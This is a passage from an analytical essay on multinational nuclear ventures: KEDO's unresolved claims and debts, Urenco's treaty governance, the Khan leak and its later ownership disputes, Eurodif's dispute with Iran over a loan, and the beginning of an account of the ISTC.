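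KEDO had expected to begin negotiating a detailed protocol on indemnity and insurance with North Korea in early 1997, but it gave Pyongyang a draft only shortly before announcing the replacement turbine contract several years later. The sponsors' side also disagreed about which nuclear liability treaty North Korea should join. American subcontractors insisted on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, while many others strongly preferred the Vienna Convention. The choice mattered commercially as well as legally because a supplier's exposure depends partly on which courts can hear a claim and which rules they apply.

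KEDO and North Korea never concluded the protocol on nuclear liability. The eight protocols that KEDO lists as concluded between 1996 and 2001 deal with transport, communications, KEDO's legal status, labour and services, use of the site, non-payment, training, and quality assurance and warranties.

KEDO may have been sensible to deal with the other subjects first, because it could not send workers to Kumho without agreed rules on travel and legal status, while nuclear liability would not become urgent until the fuel was ready. The project ended before any fuel was delivered, so KEDO never had to show whether it would keep its promise to withhold it.

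### Disputes that the staff could settle

Most of KEDO's disputes were more mundane. Aoki takes the best-documented ones largely from a 2012 history by Charles Kartman, Robert Carlin and Joel Wit. Carlin and Wit had worked on the project or the policy behind it, so the selection may favour problems the staff handled well.

Travel documents were an early difficulty because there were no diplomatic relations. The negotiators agreed that staff would carry KEDO identity cards, which served as passports. Goods could travel from South Korea by designated land, sea and air routes, but not across the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas.

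The two sides also had to compromise on what to call the reactors. North Korea objected to calling them South Korean and wanted to call them American, because the technology came from the United States. They settled on a technical description of the model, but the founders' charter, which North Korea did not sign, called it the "Korean standard nuclear plant".

Another negotiation stalled when North Korea demanded that KEDO's ships switch off their communication and navigation systems as they entered port. A North Korean delegate privately told a South Korean member of KEDO's team that his side was working to overcome strong objections from the military, and asked for time. This gave KEDO's negotiators a reason to wait rather than treat the demand as final. The two sides resolved the matter at a later meeting.

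The Kumho office handled incidents that could easily have become diplomatic disputes. When a South Korean truck driver hit a North Korean on the site, the office dealt with the case and the driver had to go home. Another time, a North Korean sought asylum in KEDO's compound, and its unarmed guards quietly turned him away. This avoided a confrontation with the authorities the project depended on, but Aoki does not report what happened to the man.

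A dispute over wages was more expensive. In 2001 North Korea withdrew its workers from the project and demanded more pay. KEDO replaced them with mostly ethnic Korean workers from Uzbekistan, a member state. This cost more than the pay rise would have, but some KEDO members thought it worthwhile because it showed North Korea that they would not give in to demands they considered unreasonable. The secretariat could hire the replacements only because a member country had suitable workers and the sponsors were willing to pay extra.

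### Disputes that needed governments

Some of the harder disputes were among the sponsors. South Korea and Japan quarrelled over whether the environmental report should call the sea between them the "East Sea" or the "Sea of Japan". The quarrel ended when the final text said only "Sea". The secretariat could not have adopted either country's name without the other's consent.

In a more technical dispute, an American industrial organisation asked KEDO to meet US construction standards for concrete anchors, and Japan hesitated to approve the additional money. Aoki reports that Tokyo did not want to set a precedent that might affect its own construction standards at home, and that its hesitation had little to do with the reactors. An engineering judgement about which anchors were safe enough for Kumho would therefore not have removed Japan's objection.

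In the other cases too, staff could usually settle a dispute if the answer applied only to the project. For example, an identity card valid for KEDO's site did not commit Washington to recognising North Korea. If a government feared that an answer would bind it elsewhere, its own officials had to agree. The dispute over liability treaties falls between the two, because lawyers could draft the terms but only North Korea could join a convention.

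The division is not exact, since North Korea's military had to approve the rules for ships and hiring Uzbek workers needed the sponsors' support. But in those cases everyone still wanted the work to continue. The staff had no comparable way to settle the enrichment crisis of 2002, when the sponsors were deciding whether to continue the project at all.

### Preserving the plant and paying the contractors

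The suspension in 2003 left KEDO's staff with an unfinished power station to preserve. KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project* describes how KEPCO and its subcontractors protected exposed steel bars and anchor bolts with membrane covers or coatings and checked them regularly. A caretaker group of about 120 people remained at Kumho. Elsewhere, contractors packed the finished reactor and turbine components, stored them in approved facilities and inspected them periodically.

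When the board ended the project in 2006, KEDO still had contracts to settle. It reached a provisional agreement with KEPCO in June, and the board approved the final version in New York on 8 December. According to Yonhap's *ROK firm to liquidate KEDO assets* (2006), KEPCO would pay the cost of liquidating the project and in return receive all of KEDO's tangible assets outside North Korea, including the components.

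At that point KEDO had 101 outstanding contracts. Subcontractors had already filed claims over 37 of them, worth about $73 million. The South Korean government had estimated that liquidation would cost $150 million to $200 million in total, but officials now said it could take three years to determine the real figure. The assets had cost about $830 million to buy or build, but nobody had published an estimate of their remaining value.

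KEPCO may therefore have made a good bargain or a poor one. Specialised reactor parts are worth little to most buyers, but KEPCO operated plants of a similar design in South Korea and was probably better placed than anyone to reuse them. The benefit to the sponsors was clearer, because they did not have to agree on another round of contributions to pay off the contractors of a project they had abandoned. Under KEDO's charter, its assets were to go first towards its obligations, and anything left over was to be divided among the members according to what they had paid. The settlement roughly followed this rule, but it transferred the uncertainty about the final bill to KEPCO, which was partly owned by the South Korean state.

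The deal did not include anything at Kumho. KEDO's workers had left in January, and North Korea now controlled the buildings and whatever equipment remained. Asia Economy's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project* includes a satellite image from December 2022 in which the site is still intact.

### Claims against North Korea, and its counterclaim

KEDO and North Korea each demanded compensation from the other side. North Korea did so first, in November 2005, as the project neared its end. It blamed the United States for overturning the Agreed Framework and demanded that Washington pay for its losses, according to AFP's *North Korea Demands Compensation For Losses Of Light-Water Reactor* (2005). KEDO's board put its own losses at $1.89 billion and had demanded that sum by January 2007, a diplomatic source told a news agency quoted by Oneindia (2007).

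In 2011 North Korea responded to KEDO's repeated demands for payment by demanding a larger sum. The amount was $5.7 billion according to the headline of the Korea Times' *NK demands $5.7 bil. over failed energy project* (2011), and $5.8 billion according to Kim's *KEDO to press NK to pay for losses* (2012). KEDO planned to reply in February 2012 with another letter asking for $1.89 billion.

Both claims depend on who broke the bargain, and the two sides never agreed on that. But North Korea would struggle to base a legal claim against Washington on the Agreed Framework, because it was not binding. A claim under the supply agreement could reach only KEDO's own assets, and in 2006 KEDO had transferred the tangible assets it held outside North Korea to KEPCO. The founders had written the clauses limiting their liability partly with accidents in mind, but these also protected them when the project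 collapsed.

KEDO's claim has not produced any money either. In 2024, when Asia Economy reviewed the case, KEDO was still sending a notice to North Korea's mission at the United Nations in the second half of every year to preserve its legal claim. North Korea had replied only once, in 2011, when it called the claim an "unfair act".

### The debt in Seoul

South Korea had provided most of its share as loans to KEDO. The government issued bonds and passed the proceeds to its Inter-Korean Cooperation Fund, which lent to KEDO without interest. North Korea was to repay KEDO in instalments over twenty years after receiving the reactors, and KEDO would then repay Seoul. Aoki notes that some KEDO members had always thought North Korea was unlikely to pay. When the sponsors cancelled the reactors, they also cancelled the delivery that would have started the repayments.

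Seoul lent KEDO 1.37 trillion won, or about $1.15 billion. Asia Economy found in 2024 that it had recovered none of the loan. KEDO paid no interest, but the interest on Seoul's own borrowing had by then reached 1.88 trillion won. The government at first borrowed more to pay this interest. Since 2012 it has used tax revenue, at an average of about 74 billion won a year.

Opposition members of South Korea's parliament challenged this arrangement in 2017. They argued that no rule required taxpayers to cover the interest, and that it made little sense to keep rolling over the debt without a plan to settle it. The government replied that paying from the general budget was fiscally sound, and the argument ended without a decision.

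Seoul cannot claim repayment directly from North Korea, because it lent the money to KEDO and KEDO holds the claim. Seoul has not forced KEDO to repay either, and the two have signed a memorandum that defers the debt until they finish negotiating what to do with the loan. In 2024 the Unification Ministry was still discussing with other ministries how to repay the principal that the government itself had borrowed.

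KEDO therefore still had a legal role eighteen years after it abandoned the reactors. In July 2026 its website still carried a notice that it would continue to exist as necessary to settle its financial and legal obligations. The founders could terminate its charter by written agreement, but Seoul would then have to decide who inherited the claim against North Korea and what to do about a loan whose borrower no longer existed.

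## Urenco: an enrichment company owned by three states

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco 25 years before KEDO. Urenco gets most of its income from selling enrichment services to power companies, whereas KEDO relied on money that its members had to approve each year.

### How a centrifuge plant works

Centrifuges separate uranium's isotopes using a small difference in weight. As Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025* describes, operators heat uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine, into a gas. They then feed it into fast-spinning cylinders. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, which leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the axis. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators pass it through a long series of them, called a cascade, until it reaches the concentration the customer ordered. The industry measures the work of separation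 in separative work units (SWU).

The same machines can make bomb material. Operators would enrich reactor-grade gas further by feeding it back through the cascades or connecting the cascades differently. Most of the enrichment work is already done by the time uranium reaches reactor grade, as the IAEA group's figures showed. Some military uses need less enrichment than a bomb. Bulin, in *Shariy hints that the UK will transfer uranium for nuclear weapons*, puts the threshold for naval reactor fuel at 20%.

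### What the partners agreed at Almelo

The three governments signed their treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it took effect on 19 July 1971. Its preamble, in the UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), gives their aim as a substantial European supply of enriched uranium for purposes other than nuclear weapons.

The treaty separates the business from its political supervision. Joint companies would build and run the plants commercially, and each government, or firms it nominated, could take an equal share. Britain and the Netherlands each hold a third of Urenco through state companies, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, own the remaining third.

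A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, supervises the business. It decides on safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts uranium to weapons, and on secrecy rules. It also decides whether information, equipment or enriched uranium may leave the three countries, where major plants may go, and whether the ownership may change. Each representative has one vote, and all decisions must be unanimous (Article II). The company must obey the committee's directives, but the committee plays no part in daily operations.

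If Urenco's governments quarrel, the company can continue with whatever they have already approved, because they have to agree before they can give it an order. A single government can still veto something new, such as an unfamiliar export customer or a new owner. At KEDO, a veto could stop all work, because the staff could do nothing until the board had approved a budget.

The governments kept tighter control while the company was small. During construction of the first 350,000 SWU of annual capacity (about 2% of Urenco's capacity in 2025), the committee also had to approve clauses with major financial implications in the main contracts between the joint companies.

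The treaty has no expiry date. No partner could give notice of withdrawal during the first ten years, but since July 1981 any of them has been able to leave on one year's written notice. The three would then have to negotiate the consequences (Article XV). They can also end the treaty at any time by unanimous consent (Article XVI). In either case, the rules on secrecy, non-proliferation and safeguards stay in force until the partners agree on new ones (Article XVII). Verdragenbank's *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany*, an entry in the Dutch treaty database, lists no withdrawals.

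A partner that stays in the treaty generally cannot compete with Urenco, because Article III bars commercial centrifuge enrichment outside the collaboration. Disputes go to the Joint Committee, then to the governments, and finally to arbitration, unless another partner objects on security grounds (Article VIII). That exception could cover most disputes about centrifuge secrets.

### Khan and the stolen designs

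Less than a year after the treaty took effect, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took a job in Amsterdam with a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he translated German centrifuge documents at the Almelo plant. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, which Pakistan used to build its own enrichment programme.

The partners had promised to ensure that their information would not help any non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire nuclear weapons (Article VI). Under the treaty, that meant any country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, including Pakistan. They had also agreed on common security procedures (Article V). But the committee's veto over technology transfers could not stop somebody who did not ask for permission, and the treaty set no penalty for a partner whose security failed.

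West Germany and Britain had good grounds to complain about Dutch security, especially since the documents Khan had translated were German. But neither could give notice of withdrawal before 1981, and neither did so afterwards. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage. An appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because prosecutors had not properly served his summons.

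The theft badly damaged the non-proliferation part of the three states' shared purpose, though Urenco's business continued. Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The leak from Urenco therefore probably contributed to the enrichment dispute that turned KEDO's sponsors against the reactor project in 2002.

### The Brazilian contract

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil several reactors, along with technology to enrich uranium and extract plutonium from spent fuel. Urenco was to enrich the uranium for the first reactors. Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members of the Dutch parliament objected that it might acquire plutonium without adequate international control.

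The export needed unanimous approval from the Joint Committee, so the Netherlands could block it. Britain and West Germany wanted the contract to go ahead. The Dutch government pressed for stricter rules on storing the plutonium and consented in 1978, having won only part of what parliament wanted.

By then West Germany was planning an enrichment plant at Gronau, about 30 kilometres from Almelo. Junge Welt's *Den Haag hängt mit drin* says the plant has operated since 1985. It made the country less dependent on Dutch politics for production, although its exports still needed Dutch consent. Brazil did not start up its first German-designed reactor until 2000.

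The dispute threatened one contract, and Urenco's plants could still serve other customers. KEDO had only one project, so when a sponsor blocked it, the organisation had nothing else to do.

### Germany's nuclear exit and the unsold shares

The partners' energy policies later diverged further. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, while Britain and the Netherlands planned new ones. *Nuclear Monitor #889*, a critical history from an anti-nuclear research centre, listed the German exit among the pressures on Urenco, along with overcapacity and shrinking orders (Bannink, 2020). But the treaty does not require a partner to use nuclear power. Germany left the Gronau plant running, and Urenco is now enlarging it.

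The owners have had more trouble leaving. In April 2013 Britain said it would go ahead with plans to sell some or all of its one-third stake, and Reuters' *UK says to proceed with plans to sell Urenco stake* reported that the Dutch and German partners had agreed. The treaty required the Joint Committee to approve any change in the company's ownership.

The governments' agreement did not lead to a sale. The owners negotiated for years over a new structure for the company, until E.ON and RWE rejected it in 2016. According to *Umbau scheitert an RWE und E.ON*, the two commercial shareholders said it would reduce Urenco's value and make their shares almost impossible to sell. They were worried about the price of their stake rather than about proliferation. Britain still owned its third at the end of 2025.

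### Submarine fuel and a German state purchase

On 29 June 2026 Urenco disclosed that Britain had formally asked it to help re-establish a supply of fuel for defence reactors. According to Dagens PS's *Tyskland kan köpa uranjätte för 44 miljarder*, British nuclear submarines run on highly enriched uranium, which Britain stopped producing in 1962 and has since obtained from the United States. Urenco owns the only working enrichment plant in Britain, at Capenhurst.

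Groups in both partner countries objected. Die Linke, a left-wing German party, said the request broke a taboo. According to taz's *Schleichende Militarisierung von Urenco*, Mareike Hermeier, one of the party's members of parliament, argued that the treaty's unanimity rule gave Germany a veto. In the Netherlands, the Laka Foundation, which documents nuclear energy and the opposition to it, accused the government of abandoning the strict separation of civil and military uses.

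The treaty leaves more room for military use than Urenco's civilian reputation suggests. Article VI forbids the partners to help non-nuclear-weapon states acquire nuclear weapons, but Britain is not such a state because it had them before 1967. The article also forbids the joint companies to make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons or other explosive devices, but a submarine reactor is not an explosive device. The newspaper junge Welt reports that Britain had a clause inserted to allow military enrichment in special cases. The treaty's seventeen articles do not expressly permit this, so Britain's case seems to rest on how narrow the bans are.

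Hermeier's argument about the veto is stronger if the work needs a major new installation, because the Joint Committee must approve the site. The Committee must also settle any questions about safeguards and secrecy. But ordinary sales to a customer inside the three countries are not on the list of matters that need its approval.

Neither partner is known to have tried to block the request. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told parliament that the request fell under the treaty and would contribute to the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies. The German government said that the plan complied with the treaty and that Britain did not intend to use uranium enriched in Germany. The Dutch government gave a similar assurance about Almelo. Separate plants made this easier, because the Dutch and German governments could accept the military work without hosting it. However,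 neither the German government nor Urenco would tell taz whether the company's research arm in Gronau would contribute.

E.ON and RWE want to sell their third of Urenco, partly because it has no strategic value to them after the German nuclear exit and partly because the growing military work has made them uneasy, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund könnte Eons und RWEs Anteil an Urenco für 4 Milliarden Euro* (2026), which cites a report in Die Welt. In November 2026, an unexplained €4 billion item for shares in energy companies appeared in Germany's draft budget. Parliamentary sources confirmed plans for the state to buy the utilities' stake, dpa-AFX's *Bund könnte Eons und RWEs Urenco-Anteil kaufen* reported, but the ministries would not comment. Parliament was due to vote on the budget in the week of 23 November.

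Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan*, citing government sources quoted in Handelsblatt, reports that there was American interest in the stake and that Britain had asked Germany to keep the company under European control. If so, Britain, which was trying to sell its own third in 2013, later asked an ally to nationalise another. The €4 billion would value the whole company at about €12 billion.

### Customers instead of annual budgets

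Urenco had revenue of €2.1 billion in 2025. Its operations generated €1.05 billion in cash, well above its reported capital expenditure of €616 million. At the end of the year, its order book of contracts for future deliveries was worth €21.3 billion and extended into the 2040s. Urenco's *Half year 2026 unaudited financial results* (2026) reports an order book of €27.3 billion at the end of June 2026. Contracts of that length let the company plan a new plant without asking three parliaments for money every year.

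Urenco takes some public money. Britain promised £196 million towards a facility at Capenhurst for uranium enriched to just under 20%, which some new reactor designs need. But Urenco can often proceed without a subsidy. It failed to win the American grants it applied for in 2025, yet in June 2026 its American subsidiary announced a multi-billion-dollar plant at Eunice, New Mexico (Urenco USA, 2026). POWER's *America's Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant* describes the investment as privately funded.

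Urenco had a capacity of 17.2 million SWU a year in 2025 and plans to add 4.6 million over the next decade. The breakdown below uses Urenco USA's figure for Eunice. The capacities of Almelo and Gronau, and the estimate of Gronau's expansion, come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). Capenhurst's capacity is roughly the remainder.

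| Plant | Capacity (million SWU a year) | Planned additions |
|---|---|---|
| Almelo, Netherlands | 5.1 | 1.5, with the second half due from 2030 |
| Gronau, Germany | 3.6 | About 0.3 |
| Capenhurst, Britain | About 4.2 | A separate line for fuel enriched to just under 20% |
| Eunice, United States | 4.3 | 0.7 by 2027, then 2.1 between 2032 and 2036 |

Urenco still needed political consent for its largest steps. The three governments had to sign the Treaty of Washington with the American government in 1992 before Urenco could take centrifuge technology to the United States, and construction at Eunice began only in 2006. In 2005 the three governments signed another treaty with France so that Areva, the French group behind the rival enrichment company Eurodif, could share in the business that develops centrifuges. These agreements took years, but existing customers kept paying during the negotiations.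 The committee's control of exports constrains Urenco more regularly. Urenco serves more than 50 customers in over 20 countries, so it depends on all three governments to keep allowing deliveries abroad.

### An untested partnership

Urenco is a partnership of close allies. All three countries belong to NATO, and all were members of the European Community and then the European Union from 1973 to 2020. They disagreed over Brazil, reactors and submarines, but none saw another as an enemy. Urenco may have lasted because its owners never wanted to destroy it, and much less because of its revenue.

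KEDO's founders were also allies, so alliance alone cannot explain why Urenco has lasted. KEDO stopped building after Washington turned against the project, whereas Urenco kept enriching uranium in Germany after the country gave up nuclear power. Urenco's income probably helped it survive that kind of disagreement among its sponsors. But KEDO also had to deal with a hostile recipient, and Urenco's business has never depended on one.

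A real break would test Urenco differently. If the Netherlands quarrelled with Britain and Germany and gave notice of withdrawal, its representative could still veto new exports and changes of ownership for the next year. The Almelo plant, with about 30% of Urenco's capacity, would be under Dutch jurisdiction, and the treaty has no provision on who would keep it. The other plants could take over some of its orders, but probably not all, because Urenco is already expanding to meet demand. The secrecy and safeguards rules would remain in force, but Britain and Germany would have no easy way to enforce them at Almelo.

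## Eurodif: what happened when Iran turned from shareholder to adversary

Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, had a hostile split between shareholders, which Urenco has so far avoided. Iran joined in 1975 under the Shah, who wanted fuel for the reactors he planned to build. Four years later a revolutionary government cancelled the orders and stopped paying. France and Iran argued over the money until the end of 1991, but Eurodif's plant kept enriching uranium until 2012.

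### How Iran bought its share

France set up Eurodif in November 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Its plant at Tricastin, in southern France, separated uranium's isotopes by forcing gas through porous barriers, an older method than the centrifuge. The partners would help pay for the plant and buy all their enrichment from it. Urenco rests on a treaty between governments, but Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains that Eurodif operated under French law alone and that only France had access to the technology. The other partners therefore had little chance to divert material or copy designs, but they also lacked information they needed to judge the company's investments.

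Iran got its chance to join Eurodif when oil producers quadrupled their prices, which left Iran rich and France short of foreign currency. *Oil for Atoms* (2022), a history based on French and American archives, describes how the Shah offered to order French reactors in early 1974, just as France was planning more than fifty of its own. His prime minister, Amir-Abbas Hoveyda, then asked for a share in Eurodif. He told the French negotiators, half-jokingly, that Iran could afford 22.5% and would buy the shares from Italy if France made no offer.

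Jean Blancard, France's chief energy official, wanted to limit Iran's stake in Eurodif to 3.5% because enrichment was a sensitive technology and he worried that Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would make similar demands. In June 1974 a French magazine quoted the Shah as saying that Iran would "certainly" have nuclear weapons, "and sooner than is believed", although Iranian state agencies called the quotation a fabrication. Blancard changed his mind that autumn, when Eurodif was in severe financial difficulty and a West German company was negotiating to sell Iran two reactors. France agreed to let Iran acquire 10% of Eurodif if Iran also lent France $1 billion.

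Iran lent money to the French Atomic Energy Commission under agreements that France's Court of Cassation, in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), dates to 23 February 1975. The French state guaranteed repayment. A separate agreement gave Iran its stake in Eurodif through Sofidif, a new Franco-Iranian company, and a right to 10% of the plant's enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment.

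An American government report from that year, quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, lists the shareholders. France held 28% directly, Italy and Sofidif 25% each, and Belgium and Spain 11% each. Sweden was no longer a shareholder. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, which gave it an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif. France owned the other 60%, so it could outvote Iran in Sofidif and controlled 53% of Eurodif in total.

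### Why the plant survived

In early 1979 Iran stopped ordering enrichment and paying its bills. In June the new government announced that it was abandoning the Shah's nuclear programme and would take no more enriched uranium. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, initially had no interest in nuclear power.

The Tricastin plant opened the same year, so Iran had already made its main contribution. Both sides accepted in court that the loan had helped to pay for construction. Iran could no longer stop the building work by withholding its next payment, as a KEDO founder could. It also had no technology to withdraw, and the plant was in France.

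Eurodif still had to replace a customer for a tenth of its output. France's own reactor programme needed a lot of enriched uranium, and Eurodif eventually supplied almost 100 reactors worldwide. French demand also absorbed some of the reactor equipment that Iran had ordered. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* reports that the French manufacturer Framatome lost a $2 billion contract for two Iranian reactors in April 1979. France used their components in two reactors at its Gravelines power station, which came online in 1985.

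A host with fewer reactors might have struggled to absorb the loss. Eurodif's partners had built their plant in the country that most wanted its product. This protected the business but left the smaller shareholders with little influence over it.

### The fight over the loan

Eurodif and Sofidif began arbitration against Iran for breaking its contracts. They also asked a Paris commercial court to attach the loan Iran had made, which would freeze the money owed on it until the underlying claim was decided. The court froze up to nine billion francs that the Atomic Energy Commission and the French state owed Iran.

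Iran replied that a foreign state's money is immune from seizure. The Paris Court of Appeal agreed in 1982, reasoning that the money would become ordinary public funds once France repaid it. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that ruling in 1984. It held that a state can lose its immunity if it has committed the money to a commercial activity and the claim arises from that activity. A court in Versailles applied this test in July 1986 and kept the freeze, and the Court of Cassation rejected Iran's final appeals in March 1989.

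Arbitrators were to decide how much Iran owed for cancelling its orders, but these rulings gave the French companies security for their claims. Iran had nothing comparable, since the plant was in France and Iran had stopped paying. Framatome pursued the loan repayments too, after an arbitral award in July 1985, as the court recounts in *Ministry for Economic and Financial Affairs (Iran) v Société Framatome* (1990).

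Meanwhile the governments negotiated, and in October 1986, less than four months after the Versailles ruling, they agreed on a partial repayment of Iran's loan. France did not deny that it owed the money, but it had a counterclaim. The Los Angeles Times article *France to Repay Some of $1 Billion Loan From Iran* (1986) put the counterclaim at $14 billion, including $9 billion for the uranium that Iran had refused. The newspaper probably mistook francs for dollars, because the freeze that Eurodif and Sofidif obtained was for nine billion francs, then roughly $1.4 billion.

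Iran's state news agency announced the first payment, of $330 million, in November 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). The Iranian parliament approved international arbitration over the loan in May 1987, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987). In June 1988 the Los Angeles Times (1988) described a further payment as the final one, but MEES's *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations* (1989) reports that France had repaid only $630 million by September 1989 and that the two governments were starting monthly talks about the rest.

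### Hostages and bombings

During these negotiations, pro-Iranian militiamen in Lebanon were holding French hostages, and their demands included repayment of the loan. Both governments denied any connection. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Asks France for $1 Billion, but Not for Hostages* reports that France's ambassador to the United Nations said Iran's request had nothing to do with the hostages. But French officials repeatedly expressed the hope that Iran would use its influence with the kidnappers after a settlement, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*.

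The militiamen released the last French hostages in May 1988, days before a presidential election. Prime Minister Jacques Chirac, a candidate, thanked Iran and raised the prospect of restoring diplomatic relations. *Release of French Captives Came With Strings Attached*, in the Deseret News, cited unnamed sources who said the deal included settling the loan. The newspaper put the loan at $2 billion, twice its actual size, so the rest of the account calls for some caution.

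The kidnappers' demand is well documented, but any secret bargain between the governments is not. France had always accepted that it owed the money, so the payments can be explained without a hostage deal. The kidnappings may have affected when it paid, and France had an obvious reason to deny this.

The evidence linking the Eurodif dispute to the bombs that killed ten people in Paris in September 1986 is weaker. At least one French investigative journalist has linked terrorist attacks in France during the 1980s to Iran's nuclear programme. But the bombers demanded the release of three convicted terrorists, not repayment of the loan.

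### Iran asks for its uranium

By 1991 Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power. The French and Iranian foreign ministers were about to sign a settlement in Paris that summer when Iran asked for enriched uranium as part of the deal. The Los Angeles Times article *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*, which relies on two French newspapers, reports that France refused. Iran had no working nuclear power station and so no obvious civilian use for the uranium, and France had just announced that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The French foreign ministry said only that a "grain of sand" remained.

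They settled at the end of the year. Arms Control Today reports that Iran received a total reimbursement of $1.6 billion, including interest, and that French firms received compensation for their losses, partly from an export insurer. If that total includes the earlier instalments, Iran earned about 3% a year on its loan, well below American inflation over the period.

Iran also kept its shares, but these no longer entitled it to any fuel. France maintained that the old supply contract had expired in 1990. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that the 1991 agreements gave Iran neither access to technology nor a right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif only took part in Eurodif's supervisory board and passed on dividends. By 2007 France was blocking Iran's dividends because a UN Security Council resolution had frozen the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

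Eurodif never delivered fuel to Iran. Iranian officials have since cited the case as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran must enrich uranium itself. They had another occasion to make this argument in the mid-2000s, when Russia proposed a joint enrichment plant on Russian soil.

Their argument omits that Iran cancelled its orders when Eurodif was ready to begin production. France was not obliged to keep a tenth of the plant idle in case Iran changed its mind. But Iran's complaint about the later refusal has some force. It had lent the money, prepaid for enrichment and remained a shareholder, yet it could not get any uranium once France distrusted its intentions. French officials had good reasons for that distrust, but this does little to reassure any government that fears it might one day be in Iran's position.

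### Proposals for a new consortium

The question of where to put the plant returned in the spring of 2025, when American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional enrichment consortium that might include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Iran insisted on enriching uranium on its own soil, while the United States wanted enrichment there to stop, at least eventually. Israel attacked Iran in June, before the negotiators had reached an agreement.

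A plant in Iran would put Tehran in roughly the position France held in 1979. If the partnership collapsed, Iran would keep the machines and the workforce, and its partners would have to sue to recover their money. Foreign staff at the plant would make a seizure harder, but not impossible. A plant in another country would make Iran dependent on a host again.

The idea resurfaced in February 2026, though it is unclear who proposed what. VietNamNet's *Đề xuất bất ngờ của Iran về làm giàu uranium*, citing the Guardian, reported discussions about linking Iran's domestic enrichment to an international consortium. Iranian sources denied that anyone had raised the idea. Tiền Phong's *Iran có thể gửi một phần uranium làm giàu đến Nga*, also citing another newspaper, attributed a narrower plan to Iranian officials, in which a regional consortium would turn enriched uranium into fuel plates and Iran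 might pause enrichment for up to three years. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, denied offering a pause. President Trump wanted Iran to dismantle its nuclear programme and surrender its stockpile, while Tehran maintained that it had a right to enrich.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. In April the deputy speaker of Iran's parliament, Ali Nikzad, described another consortium, according to Iran International's *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says* (2026). He said the United States and Saudi Arabia were to join Iran in diluting 450 kilograms of enriched uranium inside the country, but Washington backed out. This is one side's account. The project would have been much less ambitious than Eurodif, because the partners would have needed to cooperate only until they had diluted the stockpile.

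Since then, the reported proposals have concerned the stockpile rather than a joint enrichment company. In June, Trump accepted dilution inside Iran under UN inspection as one possible solution, according to an Axios report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Trump Agrees to In-Country Dilution of Iran's Enriched Uranium* (2026). In late September, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) cited sources who said Iran had offered to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party. But Iran's security chief insists that the material will stay in Iran, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Even if the offer is genuine, it would remove the stockpile without settling whether or where Iran may enrich more uranium.

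## The International Science and Technology Center: when the host state withdrew

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, lost its host state, whereas Eurodif lost a shareholder but kept its plant and host. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the ISTC, and in 2015 the centre closed its Moscow headquarters and moved to Kazakhstan.

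### Paying weapons scientists to do other work

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its weapons laboratories struggled to pay their staff. Western governments feared that people who knew how to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would sell that knowledge abroad. In February 1992 the American secretary of state, James Baker, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, announced a centre to help these weapons experts move to civilian projects. The United States, Japan, Russia and the European Community signed its founding agreement that November.

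Russia's new parliament, the Duma, was not prepared to ratify the agreement, so the governments signed a protocol to apply it provisionally. According to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, the agreement entered into force on that basis on 2 March 1994. The Duma had still not ratified it when Schweitzer (2012), the centre's first executive director, wrote about the centre's eighteen years of interim operation. The lack of ratification probably made it easier for a Russian president to withdraw Russia by decree.

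Under ISTC's *Statute* (1994), a laboratory that wanted a grant sent its proposal to the executive director, who had to get consent from the country where the work would be done. Scientific advisers could review the proposal before the director passed it to the governing board. If the board approved, the centre signed a contract with the laboratory.

The four founders had one vote each on the board, and another seat rotated among the other former Soviet members. Lev Ryabev, Russia's representative, writes in ISTC's *Annual Report 2014* that the board decided everything by consensus. Russia could therefore stop a project on its territory by refusing consent as host or by objecting on the board.

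Russia provided the headquarters, maintenance and security free of charge, and paid its own nationals on the staff. It also exempted the centre from tax. The grants were tax-free too, and went directly to the scientists, except for up to 10% for their institutes' overheads.

In return for their money, the funders got access to laboratories that had recently been secret. They could inspect and audit a project on site, usually with at least 20 days' notice, but the institute could keep them out of areas unrelated to the project. By default, a government that financed a project alone also received an exclusive, royalty-free licence to exploit the results commercially at home.

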